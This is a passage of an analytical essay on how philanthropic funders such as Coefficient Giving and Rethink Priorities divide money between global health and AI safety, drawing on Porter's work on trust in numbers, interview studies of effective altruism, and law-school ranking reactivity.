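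The health increase doesn't show that AI safety is getting a smaller share. In the forum thread *Eric Dalva's quick takes*, Dalva objected to the increase because he expected much higher returns over ten years from AI, biosecurity and several other causes. A reply quoted Moskovitz as saying that budgets were "surging" in every category in 2026. Outsiders can't work out the split without the totals for the other categories.

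Forbes India's *Change agents* reports that Tuna and Moskovitz had given away more than $4 billion, with the largest share going to global health. This may still be consistent with the plan to put at least half of all capital into long-termist work, because the couple had about $21 billion left to give, counting his fortune and their foundation, Good Ventures.

Coefficient Giving made the latest increases because it expects Good Ventures and other funders to have much more money in future, so it wants to fund good health programmes now, while saving a life is cheaper. In December 2025 it expected GiveWell's recommendations to receive a little over 10% of its giving in 2026. In July it described the increase to $1 billion as a one-off surge, and four months later it committed even more for the following years. The increases had little to do with a new comparison between nets and AI, but beliefs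 about AI did affect their timing. If advanced AI goes well and makes the world far richer, global health will need less charity later, which is a reason to spend a health budget sooner.

The two people who explained the GiveWell decisions reached the same budget but disagree about the role of worldviews. Alexander Berger, the chief executive, thinks GiveWell's safer and better-evidenced grants have some extra value as diversification. Otis Reid, who leads the health and wellbeing work, thinks the ordinary comparison of returns already captures that value.

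Coefficient Giving sometimes supports AI safety and biosecurity work by investing in companies. According to Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026), the funder will give any shares it receives from such investments directly to that charity, which buys mosquito nets. It does this to keep its AI policy work independent of the companies' profits. Because the gifts follow from a rule about conflicts of interest rather than a comparison of cost-effectiveness, they can't be used to infer an exchange rate between AI risk and malaria.

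The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the AI company OpenAI, could become a larger funder of both causes. Its stake in the company was worth about $130 billion. In October 2025 it pledged $25 billion for health and "AI resilience" together, without a time frame. In March 2026 it further promised to grant $1 billion over the next year, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026). By then it had named its priorities and the people in charge of them, but neither that report nor Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) gives a division of the money between health and AI resilience, or a rule for making one. The Observer article says that details of the funding plans would follow in the coming months.

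Even if the foundation published how it divides money between health and AI resilience, readers could infer little about how it weighs bed nets against existential risk. Its health plans include research on Alzheimer's disease and public health datasets. AI resilience covers the safety of AI models, tools for young users, and preparation for both natural and AI-enabled biological threats. Moving money between the two budgets therefore might not shift it from present lives to future ones.

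### Whether separate budgets are arbitrary

Critics say that separate budgets only hide the arbitrary step. Somebody still has to guess each budget's share and decide what counts as a worldview, instead of guessing the exchange rate that a common scale requires.

If a foundation divided its money equally among worldviews, each one's share would depend on how many worldviews were on the list. Catastrophic risk would get a third of the money under a list of three and a quarter under a list of four. Supporters of a cause could also raise its share from a third to a half by describing it as two worldviews, so that it counted as two of four instead of one of three. Dividing the money by credence solves this problem, because splitting a worldview in two also splits its credence. But somebody still has to choose the credences, and Coefficient Giving doesn't publish any.

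*EA “Worldviews” Need Rethinking* supports diversification but objects to the worldview that counts only humans and only the near future. A donor who holds it has to justify excluding animals and later people. The essay argues that neither exclusion is very plausible, which makes this worldview a weak foundation for funding global health. It proposes three alternatives: reducing suffering of every kind, reliably increasing what people can do, and backing long shots that might do enormous good. Global health would belong to the second, because healthy people go on to do useful things.

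Commenters replied that this would change which health programmes deserve money. A funder who wanted to increase human capacity might choose to help people with better prospects rather than people in extreme poverty, or might spend more on schools. One commenter added that most people who fund global health think saving a life is good in itself, whatever the survivor goes on to achieve. The essay's author answered that helping people in poor countries is so much cheaper that the funding might not change much, and that a worldview ought to be justified as well as popular. The exchange shows that setting the boundaries between budgets is a moral choice, like setting the moral weights used to compare grants, because the boundaries determine which grants compete with each other.

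Separate budgets can also waste money. Suppose a foundation's health budget saves a life for $5,000 at the margin, and its AI budget saves an expected life among people now alive for $2,400. Someone who cares only about expected lives would move money to AI safety until the marginal costs were equal. Rethink Priorities similarly objects that dividing money by cause area first can make an excellent grant lose out because of its category.

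The best reply is that a common scale also requires an arbitrary choice. In the extinction example, the result changed about a thousandfold depending on which value stayed fixed, and neither option was clearly correct. Setting a budget share also limits the damage from a mistake. If a funder gives AI safety 40% of its money and its estimate of the risk turns out to be a thousand times too high, it has misspent at most that 40%, whereas a funder who allocates its whole budget according to the estimate could misspend all of it.

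Coefficient Giving's argument supports having separate budgets but not any particular shares, since it is as compatible with giving AI safety 20% as 60%. A funder can make its choice less arbitrary by publishing the shares, the credences behind them and the conditions under which it would change them. Open Philanthropy came close to this when it announced its plan for at least 50% and about 10%. The recent announcements give the health figure in detail, but outsiders can't compare it with a total for catastrophic risk.

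## Who gains authority over funding

When a foundation's leaders divide its money by judgement, they decide how much global health matters compared with AI safety. If the foundation adopts a common scale, whoever sets the conversion factors takes over part of that decision. Specialists may lose influence, because a malaria researcher's knowledge becomes one input in a model that somebody else controls.

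In Rethink Priorities' example worldview, a risk-neutral donor ranks the AI fund far above GiveWell because of effects more than 500 years away. If malaria researchers discovered that nets save twice as many lives as previously thought, GiveWell's score would at most double and the ranking would stay the same. An analyst could remove nearly all of the AI fund's score by giving those distant effects zero weight. AI specialists still have more influence than malaria specialists, because a small change in their estimate of how often safety work backfires could turn the AI fund's score negative.

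The Cross-Cause Fund combines many worldviews, so no single weight affects its budget that much. But Rethink Priorities' staff also choose how much credence each worldview gets.

### Why officials turn to numbers

The historian Theodore Porter argued in *Trust in Numbers* (1995) that officials turn to calculation when others distrust their judgement. One of his main examples is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which builds dams and keeps rivers open to shipping. According to his chapter on the Corps, *U.S. Army Engineers and the Rise of Cost-Benefit Analysis*, people in the early twentieth century usually accepted the agency's figures on its authority alone, so the engineers had little need for standard methods. Around 1940, powerful opponents such as utility companies and railways began to dispute the figures.

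Porter's *Trust in numbers*, published by IAI, explains that once the Corps had committed to comparing costs with benefits, opponents could hold its engineers to that standard in public hearings and legal actions. The engineers soon had to turn their makeshift calculations into formal rules. Porter calls this a story of "ineluctable distrust" rather than spontaneous trust in calculation. His *The Rise of Cost–Benefit Rationality as Solution to a Political Problem* (2007) also traces the demand for standard rules to the political constraints on such agencies. The Corner House's *Cost-Benefit Analysis* adds that politicians and other agencies could challenge American experts more easily than French or British ones.

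Private donors have even more protection than French officials. No legislature votes on their budgets, and a charity they reject can't sue them for choosing another. If Porter is right, donors should feel little pressure to calculate.

American foundations once faced some of the pressure that the engineers faced. Horvath writes that Congress restricted them in 1969, when many people suspected they were tax dodges for the rich. Some people in philanthropy then hoped evaluation would show the public what it was getting for the tax breaks. By the 1990s politicians admired philanthropists again, and foundations used evaluation mainly to check on the charities they funded. By 2008 half of all foundations, and 84% of those with more than $400 million, regularly conducted formal evaluations of their grantees.

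Distrust still played a part, since a series of scandals had damaged the reputation of American charities. The president of the United Way, for example, had embezzled $1.2 million. But the engineers produced numbers to defend themselves against powerful critics, whereas charities produce them because funders insist. Numbers in philanthropy can therefore strengthen funders, who already have more power than the charities.

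Porter's account fits much better with organisations that depend on strangers' money. GiveWell's founders came from a hedge fund and had no reputation in global health, so they published their calculations to give donors another reason to trust them. Rethink Priorities is in a similar position when it asks people to let it choose between causes for them. By contrast, Coefficient Giving, which has relied mainly on one couple's fortune, has no precise formula for dividing money between its worldviews.

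But Coefficient Giving also makes detailed calculations within health, although no outsider can force it to. It may do so because it believes the calculations lead to better grants. Porter's thesis therefore better explains why some funders publish their numbers than why funders calculate at all.

Wealthy donors can also keep some control when they use somebody else's model. Anyone who gives more than $500,000 to the Cross-Cause Fund may use the Donor Compass to produce a preferred split and submit it to Rethink Priorities, which applies its own split to smaller gifts. Smaller donors who dislike that split can give elsewhere, but they can't change the fund's weights.

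### Outsiders and specialists in three fields

*Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value* (Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott, 2025) examines how effective altruists deal with specialists. Each researcher had already done a separate interview study. They spent four years comparing the results and did 40 more interviews, for a total of 217.

| Field | Original interviews | Years | Added interviews |
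|---|---|---|---|
| Neglected tropical diseases | 55, with scientists, officials and charity workers | 2013–2017 | 5 |
| Cultured meat | 76, with scientists, funders and supporters | 2010–2023 | 20 |
| AI safety | 46, with people in effective altruism, existential risk research and transhumanism | 2016–2021 | 15 |

The researchers also analysed documents in all three fields and observed people working on cultured meat. The third study originally examined transhumanism, a movement to change the human condition through technology. The interviews began with different questions and the researchers did not draw random samples, so the interviews show how people in these fields argue, but not how common each opinion is or how much funding changed because of a ranking.

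Neglected tropical diseases include leprosy, dengue fever and some 18 others on the World Health Organization's list. Campaigners introduced the label in the early 2000s to attract donors who were focused on HIV/AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria. In 2015 Max Dalton, who later directed the Centre for Effective Altruism, estimated the value of medical research for Giving What We Can, a group that encourages people to donate. He grouped HIV/AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria with the neglected diseases because they too received little money compared with other illnesses.

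Dalton had studied philosophy, politics and economics and had never worked on tropical diseases. His definition made sense for a donor who wanted to know what the next dollar would achieve, but it removed the distinction that the specialists had created to protect their diseases from competition with malaria. Some effective altruists were uneasy about this kind of work, and one asked the interviewers how far a clever non-expert could get by reading.

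But the specialists lost little authority over medicine. Taillandier and her colleagues found that effective altruists rarely dealt with scientists who studied these diseases and mostly paid to distribute treatments that already existed. An interviewee compared the effective altruists' role to running a supply line. Dalton's definition did not change the World Health Organization's list and affected only donors who chose to follow his advice.

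Cultured meat, which is grown from animal cells, brought outsiders and specialists into closer contact. Animal Charity Evaluators, which a philosophy graduate founded in 2012, recommended two charities that promote the technology. Its analysts admitted that their estimate of one charity's cost-effectiveness was too speculative. When the other charity predicted that cultured meat would be competitive in about a decade, they replied that 10 to 70 years was more realistic. They recommended both anyway because a technology that replaced farming could spare a vast number of animals.

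One interviewee guessed that 20–40% of people working on cultured meat were effective altruists. Some had founded or joined companies, which gave them influence beyond their rankings. A scientist complained that they lacked humility but welcomed their money. Another critic objected to non-experts justifying grants with "some little, tiny equation". These complaints show that specialists resented outsiders' influence, but in this field that influence probably came more from money and companies than from calculations.

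AI safety differed from both because it had no established group of specialists to push aside. Funders tried to create one by paying for academic research. A computer science professor told the interviewers that he would lose funding and support fewer students if he spent more time on the subject. A graduate student at first rejected the arguments for AI safety because they seemed to conflict with what he knew about machine learning. He changed his mind after thinking about the value of future people, in effect giving a conversion factor more weight than his training when he chose a career.

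Taillandier and colleagues conclude that effective altruists use rankings to claim expertise, but that the rankings leave plenty of room for intuition. They also found that the people who relied on the numbers often had doubts. One donor gave mainly to malaria charities despite believing that other causes had a higher expected value, and called such values "magic numbers".

### Whether the numbers moved the money

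Open Philanthropy made AI risk a priority in 2015 and did not base the decision on an estimate of lives saved per dollar. Taillandier and colleagues write that the decision followed what Open Philanthropy called a shallow investigation, in which staff talked informally with researchers and investors who had warned of global catastrophes.

Some years earlier, Karnofsky had declined to recommend the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small organisation working on AI risk. He agreed with many of its most controversial views, but he knew little about AI, and few of the people he expected to know more endorsed the institute. An open letter from the Future of Life Institute and Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* helped to change his mind. He concluded that no established field had the relevant expertise, and he knew of nobody who had clearly thought more about the problem than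 Bostrom or MIRI's staff.

That decision took authority away from mainstream AI researchers without using any conversion factor. Karnofsky first treated their lack of support as evidence against MIRI, then concluded that they weren't experts on this question. Open Philanthropy's staff didn't trust calculation instead. In one analysis, the organisation argued that neither expert surveys nor extrapolations from current progress could reliably predict AI breakthroughs.

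Large numbers still influenced the wider effective altruism movement. A researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute told the interviewers that the movement had begun with fairly clear measures of the cost of saving a life. Once people counted an astronomical number of future lives, malaria and deworming looked much less important, even without a detailed model.

The order of events also suggests that judgement came first. Rethink Priorities published its first cross-cause model in 2023, eight years after Open Philanthropy's decision, so the model can't have caused that decision, though it could still affect later ones.

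Within health, estimates of charities' effectiveness have sometimes changed what donors did. Taillandier and colleagues describe the Schistosomiasis Control Initiative, which supplies deworming drugs. Its founder, the parasitologist Alan Fenwick, reported an unexpected stream of donations after GiveWell and Giving What We Can recommended it in 2011. A year later, Giving What We Can lowered its estimate of what deworming achieves because serious errors had been found in the underlying figures, but GiveWell kept the charity among its top recommendations until 2022.

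Calculations can also make a political choice look neutral. The Army engineers needed a reputation for impartiality. *In Numbers We Trust*, in Issues in Science and Technology, notes that they also had to respect the customs of Congress, so they mixed objective and subjective elements in their analyses. An outsider can test whether a model has real authority by looking for cases in which it stopped a funder from doing something the funder wanted to do. The Cross-Cause Fund's first grants followed its model, but the fund had no earlier plan for the model to overturn.

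### How few people compare causes

In *Doing Prioritization Better*, Rethink Priorities counted staff time across ten organisations and about 222 full-time jobs, and attributed 2% of it to comparing programmes across causes. The post distinguishes this work from ranking whole causes and from ranking programmes within one cause.

| Kind of work | Full-time jobs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking programmes within one cause | 198.1 | 89.4% |
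| Ranking whole causes | 19.5 | 8.8% |
| Ranking programmes across causes | 3.95 | 1.8% |

Rethink Priorities accounted for 3.3 of the jobs in the last group, and the Global Priorities Institute, an academic centre at Oxford, for most of the rest. Open Philanthropy, which was giving away about $750 million a year, had none. It had 1.5 jobs in ranking whole causes and 59 in choosing grants within causes. A few people's views could therefore affect hundreds of millions of dollars without any detailed comparison of bed nets and AI policy.

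The exact percentage depends on some debatable choices. The first row includes 32 jobs at GovAI, which researches AI governance, although studying threats from AI isn't the same as ranking grants. It also includes about one job at the career adviser 80,000 Hours that involved comparing programmes across causes, because the organisation had decided to concentrate on AI. Leaving out GovAI raises the last row's share to about 2.1%, and moving the 80,000 Hours job to the last row raises it to about 2.2%, so neither correction changes the picture much. The people at Rethink Priorities do have an interest in showing that their kind of work is scarce, since they want donors to pay for more of it.

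A commenter on *Doing Prioritization Better* made the more basic objection that the amount of work comparing causes depends on how narrowly causes are defined. Comparing farmed with wild animals is work within a cause if "animal welfare" is one cause, but work across causes if it is split in two. A co-author replied that researchers who compare kinds of animal work still aren't comparing any of it with preventing nuclear war. Bed nets and AI policy likewise belong to different causes on any sensible division.

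Another reader, who had worked in operations, suggested that setting priorities is a form of governance because it shapes whose views count and what people accept as evidence. One of the post's authors agreed, adding that institutions built around one cause can draw on existing networks of specialists, which makes work within a cause easier, while few institutions have the remit to look across causes. The structure of most effective altruist organisations still leaves authority with people inside each field.

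That could change quickly if one of the large funders adopted a cross-cause model. The funder would have very few modellers to choose from, and most of them work for the same organisation.

### The dispute over who builds the model

This concentration led to an argument when Rethink Priorities announced the Cross-Cause Fund in May 2026. A commenter praised the work but said the researchers' backgrounds could bias it. The commenter had asked Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to rank the team's interests and earlier work. According to that analysis, half of the team had been strong advocates for animals and none had a special interest in global health. Two had worked closely on the project that produced Rethink Priorities' moral weights for animals.

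Davis answered that every effective altruist organisation, including his own, was biased about causes, which was why his published its methods and assumptions. He said the commenter had listed the wrong people. The project's leader had started her career in global health, and Davis had co-founded a health charity, managed an animal welfare fund and supported many AI projects. Claude also couldn't see the team's unpublished work or know where its members gave their own money.

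The commenter's mistake was understandable, because the fund's website linked to the team page where they had found the names. Davis's reply also showed that he had personally chosen some inputs, including the methods for combining worldviews and the 40% discount for the effects of AI. Having a varied team matters less if its chief executive makes several of the most important choices.

Davis and the commenter also disagreed about what would count as evidence of bias. Davis asked for examples of specific inputs that seemed wrong. He compared the commenter's method to counting the malaria experts at GiveWell and concluding that their backgrounds explained its malaria grants, when GiveWell might have hired them because malaria was already important to its work. He added that researchers often can't tell how a particular input will affect the final split, which makes it hard to tilt the result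 even unconsciously. The effect of the moral weights for animals is easy to predict, but anyone can inspect those weights.

The commenter replied that good economists can reach opposite conclusions from the same evidence, and that a model with so many subjective choices leaves even more room for this. Each choice might look reasonable on its own even if they all leaned the same way. Looking for one bad input wouldn't reveal this pattern, and neither would counting people's backgrounds, since someone who has worked on animal welfare may still judge health fairly. The commenter in fact thought animal welfare deserved far more of effective altruists' money than it was getting.

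Davis said some people who worked on catastrophic risks had complained that the team favoured animals, some animal advocates that it favoured the other causes, and some health specialists that it neglected health. As he acknowledged, these conflicting complaints don't prove the model is balanced, because one group of critics could still be right.

Rethink Priorities has declared that it received grants from Longview Philanthropy and the EA Animal Welfare Fund, and that GiveWell has paid it for research. These three run four of the eight funds that the Cross-Cause Fund supports. One Rethink Priorities staff member also advises the EA Animal Welfare Fund but takes no part in its decisions about grants to Rethink Priorities. Rethink Priorities says it estimates each fund's cost-effectiveness independently. Because the ties cover health, animals and catastrophic risks, they don't obviously favour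 one cause, but they could help funds that the staff already know get onto the list.

Both sides wanted other groups to build competing models. These could help locate a disagreement, as the separate WHO and IHME estimates of malaria deaths did. Suppose a team of health economists chose its own moral weights and credences for the same eight funds. The worry about backgrounds would be much weaker if the team also gave 46% to animals. If it gave 10% instead, donors could see which choices caused the difference.

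### Raters as king-makers

The philosopher Alice Crary (2021) argues in *Against 'Effective Altruism'* that groups which rate animal charities have become king-makers. She says they promote the organisations they call effective, cause others to lose part of their funding, and push some to change their missions to suit the measure. According to Crary, many animal advocates object but keep quiet because they fear alienating funders.

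Crary's main example is Animal Charity Evaluators' list for 2019. Eight of the nine charities that received its two highest ratings worked on farmed animals, and six of those eight mainly sought better conditions within industrial farming. Only two aimed more at changing the system itself. The evaluators said they had more confidence in their estimates of short-term improvements than in estimates of long-term change. She thinks this bias counts against groups such as animal sanctuaries and vegan organisations in Black and Brown neighbourhoods, which reach people through churches and local markets.

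The list shows what the evaluators preferred, but not that any charity changed its mission, and Crary names none that did. Fear of funders could explain why examples are hard to find, but it would also make her claim hard to check. One of the two exceptions on the list, the Good Food Institute, promotes alternatives to conventional meat, including cultured meat, whose prospects the evaluators considered very uncertain. Evaluators can evidently support a long-term bet when they expect a large enough benefit.

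Crary argues that some values are visible only to people with the right sensitivity to a situation, and that an evaluator who tries to judge from a neutral position can't see them. Adding better measures of social change to the ratings therefore wouldn't satisfy her. If she is right, specialists and local activists can't pass on what they know by entering it in a spreadsheet. A defender of rating could answer that activists in the same place often disagree, and donors still have to choose between them. Even so, her argument gives funders a reason to let people who know a place make some of the decisions, instead of only asking them for data.

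AI safety has so few large funders that one of them can have great power over which organisations succeed, even without a common scale. An organisation that it rejects may struggle however the decision was made. If the funder used a published model, the organisation can at least dispute it, whereas funders who rely on informal judgement often give only a refusal.

### How law schools reacted to rankings

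Crary claims that charities change their missions to suit a measure, which is a form of reactivity. Espeland and Sauder studied reactivity in American law schools, using observation and more than 200 in-depth interviews with law students, deans and other administrators to find out how people responded to the *U.S. News* rankings. They published their results in a 2007 article, *Rankings and Reactivity*, and a 2016 book, *Engines of Anxiety*.

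During much of the period studied, reputation surveys made up 40% of a law school's score. Students' test scores and grades, together with the share of applicants admitted, made up 25%, graduates' employment 20%, and spending and other resources 15%. Schools responded to each part. Some moved scholarship money from students who needed it to applicants with high scores on the law school admission test. Many spent heavily on brochures for the academics and lawyers who filled in the reputation surveys.

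Other responses improved a school's numbers without improving its teaching. The magazine once counted only full-time students' test scores, so some schools admitted applicants with lower scores as part-time students. Some gave their own graduates temporary jobs, which raised the employment rate. Espeland and Sauder call this gaming. It spread partly because administrators suspected competitors were already doing it and that an honest school would fall behind.

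The researchers identified two main ways the rankings changed behaviour. The first was commensuration, which drew everyone's attention to differences in score and away from qualities the formula didn't cover. The second was the self-fulfilling prophecy. Suppose two schools are equally good, but random variation puts one several places higher. More strong applicants choose that school, its test scores rise, and people who remember the ranking give it a better reputation the next year, so after a few rounds the random difference becomes a real one.

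Even the strongest law schools found it difficult to leave the U.S. News rankings. In November 2022, Yale and Harvard said they would stop giving the magazine their data, and many other law schools followed. The magazine changed its formula but kept ranking them using public information. By contrast, a charity that refuses to give an evaluator data usually just loses its chance of a recommendation.

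Reacting to a measure can also do good. If a malaria charity finds a cheaper way to deliver nets to the same families, it improves its score and can save more lives. The danger is greatest when the measure is only a stand-in for the goal. Suppose, with invented figures, that a charity can deliver nets in a town for $6 each or in remote villages for $9 each, and that it takes 1,400 nets to avert one death in the town but only 700 in the villages. A funder who rewards low costs per net will push the charity towards the town, even though averting a death costs $8,400 there and $6,300 in the villages.

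### Whether health and AI safety grantees react

Some American charities have described pressures like those on law schools. The director of a charity for low-income families told Horvath that new donors "want to know how we rank from an outside source" rather than see its work for themselves. The head of a women's shelter regretted having to do things online that people ought to do in person. These remarks suggest that measurement changed how charities dealt with donors and clients. Neither charity worked on malaria or AI, and neither director mentioned a cross-cause model.

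Some evidence suggests that measures affect which global health charities exist. Ambitious Impact, one of the ten organisations in *Doing Prioritization Better*, researches promising programmes and helps people start charities to run them. A founder who picks an idea from that research fits the charity's work to the measure from the start. This can affect the field in a similar way to reactivity, though it isn't quite reactivity in Espeland and Sauder's sense because no existing organisation has changed what it does. Fenwick spoke at effective altruist events after his charity was recommended, which shows that he sought support from a new group of donors, but not that he changed the treatment he delivered.

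Funders have influenced AI safety researchers' choices, but the cases Taillandier and colleagues report don't show researchers responding to a score. One graduate student changed direction after finding an argument about future people convincing, and a professor stayed away from the subject because of worries about ordinary academic funding. Researchers could separate reactions to the score from reactions to the money by comparing proposals from the same groups before and after a funder adopted a cross-cause model, and by interviewing staff whose proposals had changed.

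A law school can improve its rank by raising the median test score of its students, but an AI safety group's score depends mostly on an analyst's guess, so the easiest way to improve it may be to influence the guess. For example, a group whose research applies both to present-day fraud and to the loss of control over advanced AI could write more about loss of control in its proposals without changing the research.
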